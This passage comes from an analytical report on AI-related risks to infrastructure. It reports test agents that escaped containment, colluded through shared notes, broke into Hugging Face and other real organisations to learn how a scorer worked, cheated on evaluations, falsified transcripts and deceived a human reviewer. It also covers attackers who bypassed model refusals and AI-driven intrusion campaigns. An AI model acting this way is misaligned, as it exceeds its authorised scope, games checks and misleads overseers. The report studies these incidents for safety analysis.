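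The most direct remedy is a ride-through requirement, which obliges a site to stay connected through brief disturbances of a given size. There is a precedent in wind and solar plants, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of how their electronics were set. PJM agreed voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks data centres have the same problem and are "too sensitive".

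On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. The first set will not include the most useful part, a ride-through requirement, which PJM expects in 2027. NERC also narrowed its draft, raising the planned threshold for registering computing sites from 20 MW in May to 50 MW by August. PJM (2026) proposed its own ride-through rules in September, and *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that both organisations filed proposals with federal regulators in November. Texas has recently adopted its own rules, and Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* describes a draft NERC paper that recommends them as a starting point for the rest of the continent.

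The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, objects to rules that single out one industry. This objection has some merit, because oil and gas sites have also disconnected from the grid simultaneously. The coalition also asks regulators to respect the limits of its members' equipment. Those limits are a matter of cost as much as engineering, since the backup systems exist to protect expensive computers from poor-quality power.

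Timing matters because the number of data centres is growing. By December 2024, Dominion had contracts to supply them with 40 gigawatts. Its record demand from all customers, set in July 2026, was about 25 gigawatts. Much of the contracted data-centre capacity may never be built, but if even a quarter of it is and the settings stay the same, a faulty bolt could remove far more than 3,800 MW of load.

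The same backup generators can help the grid when its operators control them. Skinner reports in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that demand is expected to rise in 21 of the 23 regions NERC assessed, partly because of data centres. In an emergency, grid operators can seek authority to order large sites to run on their own generators, which frees electricity for everyone else.

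#### How much of this is AI

NERC established that the load lost in 2024 consisted entirely of data centres, but it did not establish what their computers were doing. The category in its alert covers AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data centres. A conference presentation by NERC (2026) lists events that involved only cryptocurrency sites.

Estimates of AI's share of electricity demand are rough, because companies rarely publish what they use. The International Energy Agency put data centres of all kinds at about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put them at 4.4% of US electricity in 2023. Writing in *Joule* in 2025, Alex de Vries-Gao used the number of AI chips that manufacturers could produce to estimate that AI accounted for up to a fifth of data centres' demand in 2024 and might approach half by the end of 2025. His estimate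 for 2024 and the International Energy Agency's together imply that AI used at most about 0.3% of the world's electricity that year. AI's share is much higher in places where data centres cluster, such as northern Virginia, but national and global figures don't show these local differences.

Rapid swings in power use are a problem especially with AI training. When thousands of chips train a model, they alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls together. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports swings of tens of megawatts. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives two reasons for the highest alert, "significant oscillations" within seconds and the sudden departures of loads from the grid.

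In all these cases AI is a large electricity load, like a steelworks. No AI system decided to disconnect anything, and the switching in Virginia followed fixed rules that would have worked the same way in a data centre that handled only email. The events are therefore not evidence about whether AI could attack or mismanage a grid. The sudden loss of data-centre demand is established. AI's contribution to it is "disputed" because nobody has measured it. A blackout caused this way is "argued", though the argument rests on well-understood engineering and on the three smaller events in Virginia.

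### How far essential organisations rely on general AI

Besides adding load, AI can cause disruption if a service stops while organisations depend on it for work they cannot postpone. The evidence on this comes mostly from surveys, which are limited to what organisations know and choose to report about themselves.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three-quarters of them used AI of some kind. Foundation models, the technology behind general AI systems, accounted for 17% of uses, and the rest were mostly older, specialised tools. Firms rated 16% of uses as highly important to the business, and in 2% of uses the AI made decisions with no human involvement.

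In the same survey, a third of the AI uses came from outside companies. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those named, and the top three cloud suppliers made up 73%. This is considerable concentration, but the shares measure how often firms named a supplier, not how much essential work depended on it. A bank that uses a chatbot to draft memos counts the same as one that uses the same company's model to screen payments. The answers are also two years old, which is a long time for this technology.

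In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, named dependence on a few AI suppliers as a potential threat to the financial system. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that most authorities were still at an early stage of collecting data on the subject. The warning is therefore based on the general argument about shared suppliers and on market concentration, not on a count of banks that would have to stop work.

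The US Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that the AI inventories of 11 federal agencies listed 32 uses of generative AI for 2023 and 282 for 2024. Each entry counts the same, whether it is a trial of a writing assistant or a system that sorts benefit claims, so a ninefold rise in entries could mean a much smaller rise in dependence.

A US government survey found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI with their patient records in 2024, but this figure does not measure reliance on general AI systems. Most of these tools do one job, such as estimating a patient's risk of readmission. They often run inside the records software, so they depend on its supplier and would keep working if ChatGPT failed.

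The main official document for power and water companies is advisory. In December 2025, the US cyber agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the computers that control physical equipment. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety, to make sure they can run without the AI, and not to let large language models make safety decisions. If plants follow this advice, an interruption of an AI service would make them somewhat less efficient but have little other effect. The guidance cannot show how many plants follow it.

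### What happened when AI services stopped

OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT and the API that other companies use to build on its models, failed for more than four hours on 11 December 2024. According to the company, a new monitoring tool made the machines in its largest clusters all send demanding requests at once to the system that manages them. This overwhelmed the system, so engineers could not use it to remove the tool. They had tested the tool on a smaller cluster, where the problem did not appear. Microsoft's outage of November 2026 was similar in that a change passed its tests, the tests did not reproduce the load, and the failure obstructed recovery.

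A longer interruption, on 10 June 2025, began when a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's specialised servers from the network, and it lasted for much of the day. Chatbot users and software developers complained loudly in both cases. The company's reports cover only its own systems, so they do not show which of its customers' systems stopped working.

An organisation that keeps a second AI supplier as a backup may lose both at the same time. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had outages within a few hours. TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users might have overloaded the other two by switching to them, which is plausible but unproven. A clearer case came in November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many people. Both services depended on Cloudflare, which organisations paying for both as insurance had probably not considered.

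Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model launched in June 2026, was out of service for about 18 days. Because the model was so new, few customers had probably built essential work around it, and those who had kept an older model could switch back. The suspension is therefore a weaker test of dependence than its length suggests. Even a two-day outage of a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be more informative.

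The established harm from the interruptions described here is that people waited, switched to another tool or did the work themselves. None is known to have stopped a hospital, a payment system or a utility. This is some evidence that essential services could still manage without general AI at the time, but it is limited, because a clinic that lost an afternoon's work to a failed AI service would have little reason to publicise it. Interruptions of AI services are graded "observed", and the failure of an essential service because of one is still graded "argued". The second grade could change without any new kind of outage if organisations replace the staff who used to do the work by hand.

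## Real intrusions by people using AI and by AI agents under test

Hackers have used AI agents to break into banks, online shops and software companies. Agents under test have also broken into outside organisations without anyone telling them to. In several cases, records of the agents' actions directly show AI's role. The known harm is mostly stolen data and unauthorised access. The longest interruption among these cases began when a company switched off its own product.

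### From espionage to mass break-ins

Anthropic disclosed an early case in November 2025, the attacks with Claude Code that Bengio described to Transformer. By the company's account, the attackers used the agent against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. They got the model to treat the attacks as defensive testing for a security company. It then did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. It also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

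Anthropic could see how the attackers used AI because they were using its service. Outsiders had less evidence, because the company did not name the victims or publish technical traces they could check. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret, because a person who chooses the targets and decides what to steal may do only a tenth of the work and still be essential. The attackers wanted information, and Anthropic did not report that any victim's services had stopped.

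In October 2026, Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) described a hacker's break-ins at the websites of more than 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had been searching for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform that sets AI agents to work on a problem. He found about two dozen that criminals were using and, because these copies were exposed, could watch the agents at work.

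NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story, reports that the agents tried more than 1,200 sites from 25 September, following instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. A hundred of them done one after another would take more than three months, but the campaign took about three weeks because agents can work in parallel. Fagerland put the cost of the AI models at roughly $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in and $4 per site tried. At that price, a hacker can afford to attack small shops that would not be worth a day of a skilled person's time.

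The evidence for AI's part is unusually good here, because Fagerland saw the agents' activity and Reuters reviewed it independently. The number of victims is less certain, because it comes from the Cairn data and agents can overstate their success, as Claude did in 2025. The appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed a break-in at a site that held only product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker took, and none of the replies it printed mentions an interruption. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* reports that the hacker apparently wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems, which he or she could use later to steal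 money.

According to HuffPost Greece, the security company Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking attackers had used the coding agent Cursor to enter seven organisations. In September, Gambit recorded a mass attack by AI agents on 25 companies, in which at least 600,000 credit cards were stolen.

### ARTEX and the warnings of November 2026

On 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a program that its developer released in August for testing an organisation's defences. ARTEX turns a goal written in plain words into commands for AI agents to carry out. It has no AI model of its own and can connect to almost any, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The FBI said that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). It also said that the tool let people with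 "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once.

The attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that did not noticeably refuse such work. The developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies still circulate. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this count does not show how many of the consoles belonged to criminals.

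iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists the main campaigns:

| Attackers | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-speaking attacker, who also used Claude Code | Three South Korean banks | Exposure of about 67,000 people's personal data |
| A South Korean gang, which mostly used ARTEX | More than 90 organisations | Theft of about 8.2 million records; seven arrests |
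| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine break-ins |
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | More than 2,250 customers of the software company ConnectWise | At least 162 break-ins |

The last two campaigns show that attempts can far exceed successes. As far as investigators know, Vapor Panda got into fewer than one in twenty of its targets. Amazon recorded what seemed to be ARTEX agents on its decoy systems, but it had only moderate confidence that the tool was ARTEX and could not verify what the agents claimed to have done elsewhere. In one of the campaigns Amazon described, the agents covered the campaign's costs by stealing keys to commercial AI models and using those models to search for more keys.

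Google published its own report on 16 November. According to Business Standard, Google found that attackers had moved from asking chatbots for help to using tools that carry out tasks with little human involvement. Google based this on investigations with its subsidiary Mandiant, which had seen such tools in live intrusions. These cases are separate from the FBI's and support its general point. India's national cyber response team, CERT-In, described a campaign in which AI-driven tools let attackers make unauthorised money transfers within a few hours of entry instead of days.

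By 17 November, no evidence had emerged linking ARTEX to that month's outages, according to Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*.

### The ConnectWise shutdown

ConnectWise sells software to firms that run computers for small and medium-sized companies. One of its products, Cloud Backup, backs up email and files using a credential (a digital key) that opens every customer's Microsoft 365 account. In October 2026, attackers used a stolen copy of that key. *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised access to at least 162 organisations' accounts.

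ConnectWise responded by suspending Cloud Backup and two related products. Customers could not restore data while the service was offline, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*. ConnectWise announced the break-in on 17 October and, according to Kovar's *ConnectWise CTO* (2026), finished restoring the service on 28 October. The interruption therefore lasted about 11 days, though some customers regained access earlier. ConnectWise found no sign that the attackers had reached the stored backups.

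The evidence for AI's part comes mainly from Microsoft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* reports that the company attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, which used ARTEX and attempted 2,900 sign-ins a minute. ConnectWise acknowledged these findings. But speed alone does not show that AI was involved, because an ordinary program could also try 2,250 accounts once each in less than a minute. Huntress saw sign-ins a few seconds apart in a fixed order and concluded that an automated script was working through a list.

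The hardest step was probably stealing the key, and ConnectWise did not explain how that happened when it announced the break-in. Microsoft's findings make it likely that the attackers used AI, but it is unclear whether they needed it. AI's contribution to the interruption is therefore "disputed". So many organisations were exposed because they all depended on one supplier whose key opened all their accounts, and a thief could have used that key without AI.

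### Power, water, transport and health care

No AI-assisted attack has been shown to have interrupted power, water, transport or health care. In its warning, the FBI lists energy and health care among the industries that ARTEX users have targeted, but IBTimes UK notes that the FBI does not name any hospital or government department that attackers entered. Storm-0940 has also targeted energy companies, but its main aim is to steal data.

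Such an attack may still have happened. After criminals lock a hospital's records, investigators try to find out how the attackers got in and how to restore the files. They may be unable to tell whether a chatbot wrote some of the attackers' code.

The attackers' motives may also explain the pattern. Spies and card thieves usually want the victim's systems to keep running, because an outage would expose the intrusion. Ransomware groups, which lock files and demand payment, profit from stopping a service. The cyber threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) reported that these groups still relied on established ways of breaking in during the first half of 2026. It also found that attackers were mostly using AI to improve existing malicious software, not to conduct fully autonomous attacks. ARTEX appeared only in August, so these findings may already be out of date.

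### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it had not asked them to attack anyone outside the test. The technical report by OpenAI gives the following sequence:

1. In May, some agents in training received tasks that they could not complete without internet access, which OpenAI had blocked. They began leaving notes for one another on a shared server meant only to supply software. Around 26 May, an internal team observed the notes and some forbidden internet access.
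2. On 26 June, agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym took administrator control of that server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
3. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and made it unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
4. From 8 July, agents found new ways to leave notes and to reach the internet through the same software service. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, together with flaws in the company's systems, to get into its network.
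5. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access in several parts of the network.

The AI agents' role in the intrusion is well established. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and two of them matched credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after detecting the theft. Hugging Face also found the address of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. The agents were in a test, but Hugging Face was a real company outside it, so the intrusion is graded "observed".

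*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the agents worked together. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them used the shared message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

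Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the codes that would count as proof of success, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their records and reject a code obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

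OpenAI does not mention any interruption of Hugging Face's services in its account of the break-in. It says the incident did not affect the availability of its own products, which is not evidence either way about Hugging Face. The only outage OpenAI attributes to the agents is that of its software server on 4 July. This is an observed case of AI agents stopping a service by overloading it, but only inside one company's research network.

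### Other tests that reached real systems

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The tests had been set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's report on the disclosure. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

An OpenAI agent also broke into a database belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal evaluation. HuffPost Greece reports that the agent reached public and non-public records, and calls this the first known case of an AI hacking a government network. Its brief account does not mention any interruption of care or payments.

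Business Standard reports that CERT-In described several incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority during research and evaluation and read business records containing personal or confidential information. The organisations had not detected this themselves and learned of it because the AI providers disclosed it.

### Rogue agents or lax containment?

Many commentators called the agents in the Hugging Face case "rogue", but Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, disagrees. He says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do" and that OpenAI's containment was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the break-in an example of negligence.

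Their explanation accounts well for how the agents got out. Many test environments shared one set of login details for the software server, which let agents exchange notes without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI had about two months of warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several and failed to act on them. OpenAI had also trained the model that did most of the damage to be persistent and to work with other agents, which lends some support to Misra's point about training.

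More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during one period quickly joined the attack. Poor containment does not explain why so many did. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers. Some even ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. This is the best evidence for the opposing view, that large numbers of agents can act together beyond their authority.

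OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", so it goes too far to say that they did "exactly what they were trained to do". The company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Some of the containment worked, since OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent got through only by exploiting flaws in the software server. Calling the agents "rogue" is also misleading if it suggests that they had a cause of their own, because they were still trying to pass the test that OpenAI had given them.

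The two views are compatible, since one concerns the agents' behaviour and the other concerns the barriers around them, but they differ on where something similar could happen. If lax testing was the main problem, better isolation should largely solve it. If the behaviour is the greater concern, the risk extends to agents that companies deliberately connect to the internet. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

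### Who reports these cases, and which ones are missing

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face case was only partly independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which left out most of the period when staff had missed warnings. The investigators took no payment and saw more than a thousand unedited transcripts. However, they had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The transcripts were also slightly unreliable, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those examined.

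METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

An AI company's interests can bias its reports in either direction. It may play down an incident to avoid blame, or emphasise its model's abilities to impress customers and investors. A victim may prefer to blame a break-in on an AI-equipped foreign state rather than on its own poor security. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the smaller security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they benefit when customers are worried. But not all their findings serve that interest. Huntress attributed the activity it saw to an ordinary script, and Recorded Future found little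 sign of fully autonomous attacks.

Undetected cases are harder to allow for. Fagerland found only hackers who had left their control panels exposed, and Amazon saw only agents that attacked its decoys. Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign because it ran the model that the attackers used, but a hacker who runs an openly available model on private computers leaves no record with an AI company. ARTEX makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms, so investigators are more likely to notice it than an AI tool that works quietly.

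## Tests of whether AI can attack infrastructure

Researchers test whether AI models can attack infrastructure on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts an attack of many steps, because testing on a working power station would be unsafe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has built several. Models can now take over its simulated company networks without human help, and one has completed a short attack on a simulated industrial control system. None of these tests involved a staffed utility that was defending itself.

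### The 32-step range

Experts build a range by arranging simulated computers, services and security flaws so that each successful step makes the next one possible. In AISI's ranges, the model starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in first. It then works alone until it reaches the goal or uses up its allowance of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes.

The Last Ones is a test range that imitates a company network. Attackers must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.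 In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 about a quarter of the time. The models' progress from never finishing the range to finishing it repeatedly is much clearer. AISI expects that the models would do better with more than the 100 million tokens it allowed per attempt.

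A solved task is good evidence of hacking skill only if the model followed the rules. In AISI's narrower tests, a model has to find hidden text by an intended route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one study broke the rules in some runs, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model reached its answer.

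These results go out of date quickly. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The tasks can barely measure the newest models' abilities, because only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

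### Cooling Tower, the industrial test

A utility can lose its office network and still supply electricity. To interrupt the supply directly, an attacker usually has to reach the industrial control system, the computers that operate pumps, valves and other equipment. Among AISI's tests, the cyber range Cooling Tower is the closest to physical infrastructure. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

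Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range in April. It got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so AISI cautioned that the failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In May the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

The model completed the simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which shows that it could also handle the industrial part of this range. AISI did not explain in its announcement where the other seven attempts went wrong. The test involved one model and one simulated system that nobody was defending, and the model had access to the network from the start. The grade for an AI attack on an undefended control system is therefore "shown in tests". The result cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks would succeed at real utilities.

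More evidence of this kind may be slow to arrive. *CTI-CRS* (Bajraktari, 2026), a master's thesis on designing an industrial range, notes that existing ranges focus largely on office technology.

### A harder company network

AISI spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Press accounts describe Zero Energy as a company network and mention no industrial equipment, despite its name. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way to take it over.

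AISI published the results in early December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Because of a setup error, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though without login details. The results therefore concern what a model can do once it is inside, and AISI plans a version that also tests whether it can get in.

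Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

GPT-6 Astra's success in other tests depended heavily on the target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. In a laboratory, however, it defeated the protections of a widely used browser and an operating system while OpenAI's own experts watched without giving it any ideas. OpenAI concluded that the model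 had reached "Critical", a level in its safety framework that involves attacks on well-protected systems without human guidance. Neither set of tests covered a utility's control system.

A real attack disrupted a British public service shortly before the Zero Energy results came out. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that millions of people on benefits still couldn't use many of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services on the fifth day. Both TRT Haber and Engadget describe the attack as AI-assisted, but neither explains what AI contributed, and the government had not yet named the attacker. AI's part in the disruption is therefore "disputed".

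### Attacks that nobody requested

Agents may also attack systems that nobody told them to attack, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, while testing seven models on two cyber ranges. It had switched off the models' filters that block hacking and given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent cases.

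In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and deceived people to get it approved. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. However, AISI judged that several cases had come close to causing harm, because people's vigilance had prevented it and there was no technical barrier to stop it if they had failed.

Faulty instructions from AISI contributed to this behavior. In some runs, they led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. But some agents went beyond the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

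AISI later built a simulation to test for the same behaviour safely. Other AI models simulated the computers and the internet, so nothing could reach a real system, and AISI again switched off the classifiers. The agent faced a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack against targets outside the challenge in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that others use.

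OpenAI's system card, published about four weeks earlier, gives a lower figure for GPT-6 Astra, 60 of 499 samples, or 12%. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting. The card also reports that attacks fell to 2 of 500 samples when AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. The model often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

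AISI's main reservation is that the model may have detected that it was in a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do on real networks. According to OpenAI's card, however, other companies' models in earlier incidents wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they attacked. A model could therefore do real damage after mistaking a real network for a test.

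None of the reported targets was a utility. The danger to infrastructure is that power and water companies may also use the corrupted software. AISI's results do not show how far such an attack would spread or whether it would interrupt a service.

The July attempts against real people are graded "observed" and the simulated attacks "shown in tests". Neither percentage is an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI chose unusually difficult conditions and public versions of the models have safeguards.

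### Self-replication

An attack would be harder to stop if the AI system behind it could copy itself to other computers, because the copies would keep running after someone switched off the original. To do this without human help, a system would have to obtain its own model files, find and pay for computers to run them, and keep the copy working. Researchers can test these skills separately without letting a model spread. AISI published a set of such tests, RepliBench, in 2025.

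AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of its testing. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI found early signs of skills linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments. None of the models it tested had shown harmful behaviour spontaneously.

A model that can manage each skill separately may still fail at the whole task. If replication required four skills and a model had an independent 60% chance of managing each one, it would manage all four only 13% of the time. Real conditions add obstacles, such as cloud companies that check who their customers are. But AISI's reassurance about spontaneous behaviour predates the July 2026 incident, in which models acted harmfully without instructions, though not to copy themselves. The component skills are rated "shown in tests", and an AI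 system that spreads by itself through real networks is still rated "argued".

### What separates a range from a utility

A real power or water company has people and equipment that could stop an attack or limit the damage. The table shows how far the tests have included them.

| Feature of a real utility | Effect on an attack | Have the tests included it? |
|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | They can cut off an intruder partway through | Not in The Last Ones or Cooling Tower; AISI plans ranges with real-time response |
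| Alarms | The attacker has to avoid attention | The same two ranges had no penalty for triggering alerts; Irregular tested evasion separately, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time on average |
| Varied old equipment | An attack that works at one plant may fail at another | Cooling Tower imitates only one control system |
| Physical safety systems | They can shut equipment down before it breaks | AISI's published summaries mention none |
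| Manual operation and repair | Staff can restore service without the usual computers | AISI's published summaries mention neither |

The more steps an attack takes, the more chances defenders have to stop it. If they have a 10% chance of stopping an intruder at each step, the intruder would get through seven steps 48% of the time but 32 steps only 3% of the time. Cheap agents partly offset this, because an attacker who can afford to try a hundred companies can still expect to succeed against about three.

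Old equipment may be unusual enough that an attacker doesn't understand it, but the company may also be unable to update or monitor it. Haigh therefore advises taking such systems offline.

Safety systems, manual operation and repair mostly affect the consequences of an attack. If a safety system shuts down a turbine, customers may still lose power, but the company may need only hours to restart it instead of months to replace it. A test on a cyber range can show that a model reached its goal, but not how long a town would go without electricity.

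The lack of safeguards in these tests may matter less over time. Filters on public models hinder most attackers, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them. AISI found that recent open models had hacking skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will match the later jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If the gap stays the same, an open model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities would appear in the first few months of 2027.

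## Experiments and field evidence on AI in decisions

AI can disrupt an institution without breaking into its systems if officials rely on its advice and the advice is poor. The damage depends on how often AI decides badly, how readily people defer to it, and whether many decisions fail together. Bad advice does little harm if officials catch the mistakes, and if one office misses them, the harm is limited to the people that office serves. Disruption on the scale of a large outage would require many offices to follow the same bad advice at about the same time.

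### AI judgement in war games

Nobody can safely test an AI system's judgement in a real military crisis, so researchers use war games, in which players make decisions for countries in an invented conflict. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five language models available in 2023, with a single model playing all eight countries in each game. Each game lasted 14 turns. On every turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran ten games for each combination of model and starting scenario. They converted the actions into an escalation score, in which a de-escalating action counted −2, a non-violent escalation 12 and a nuclear action 60.

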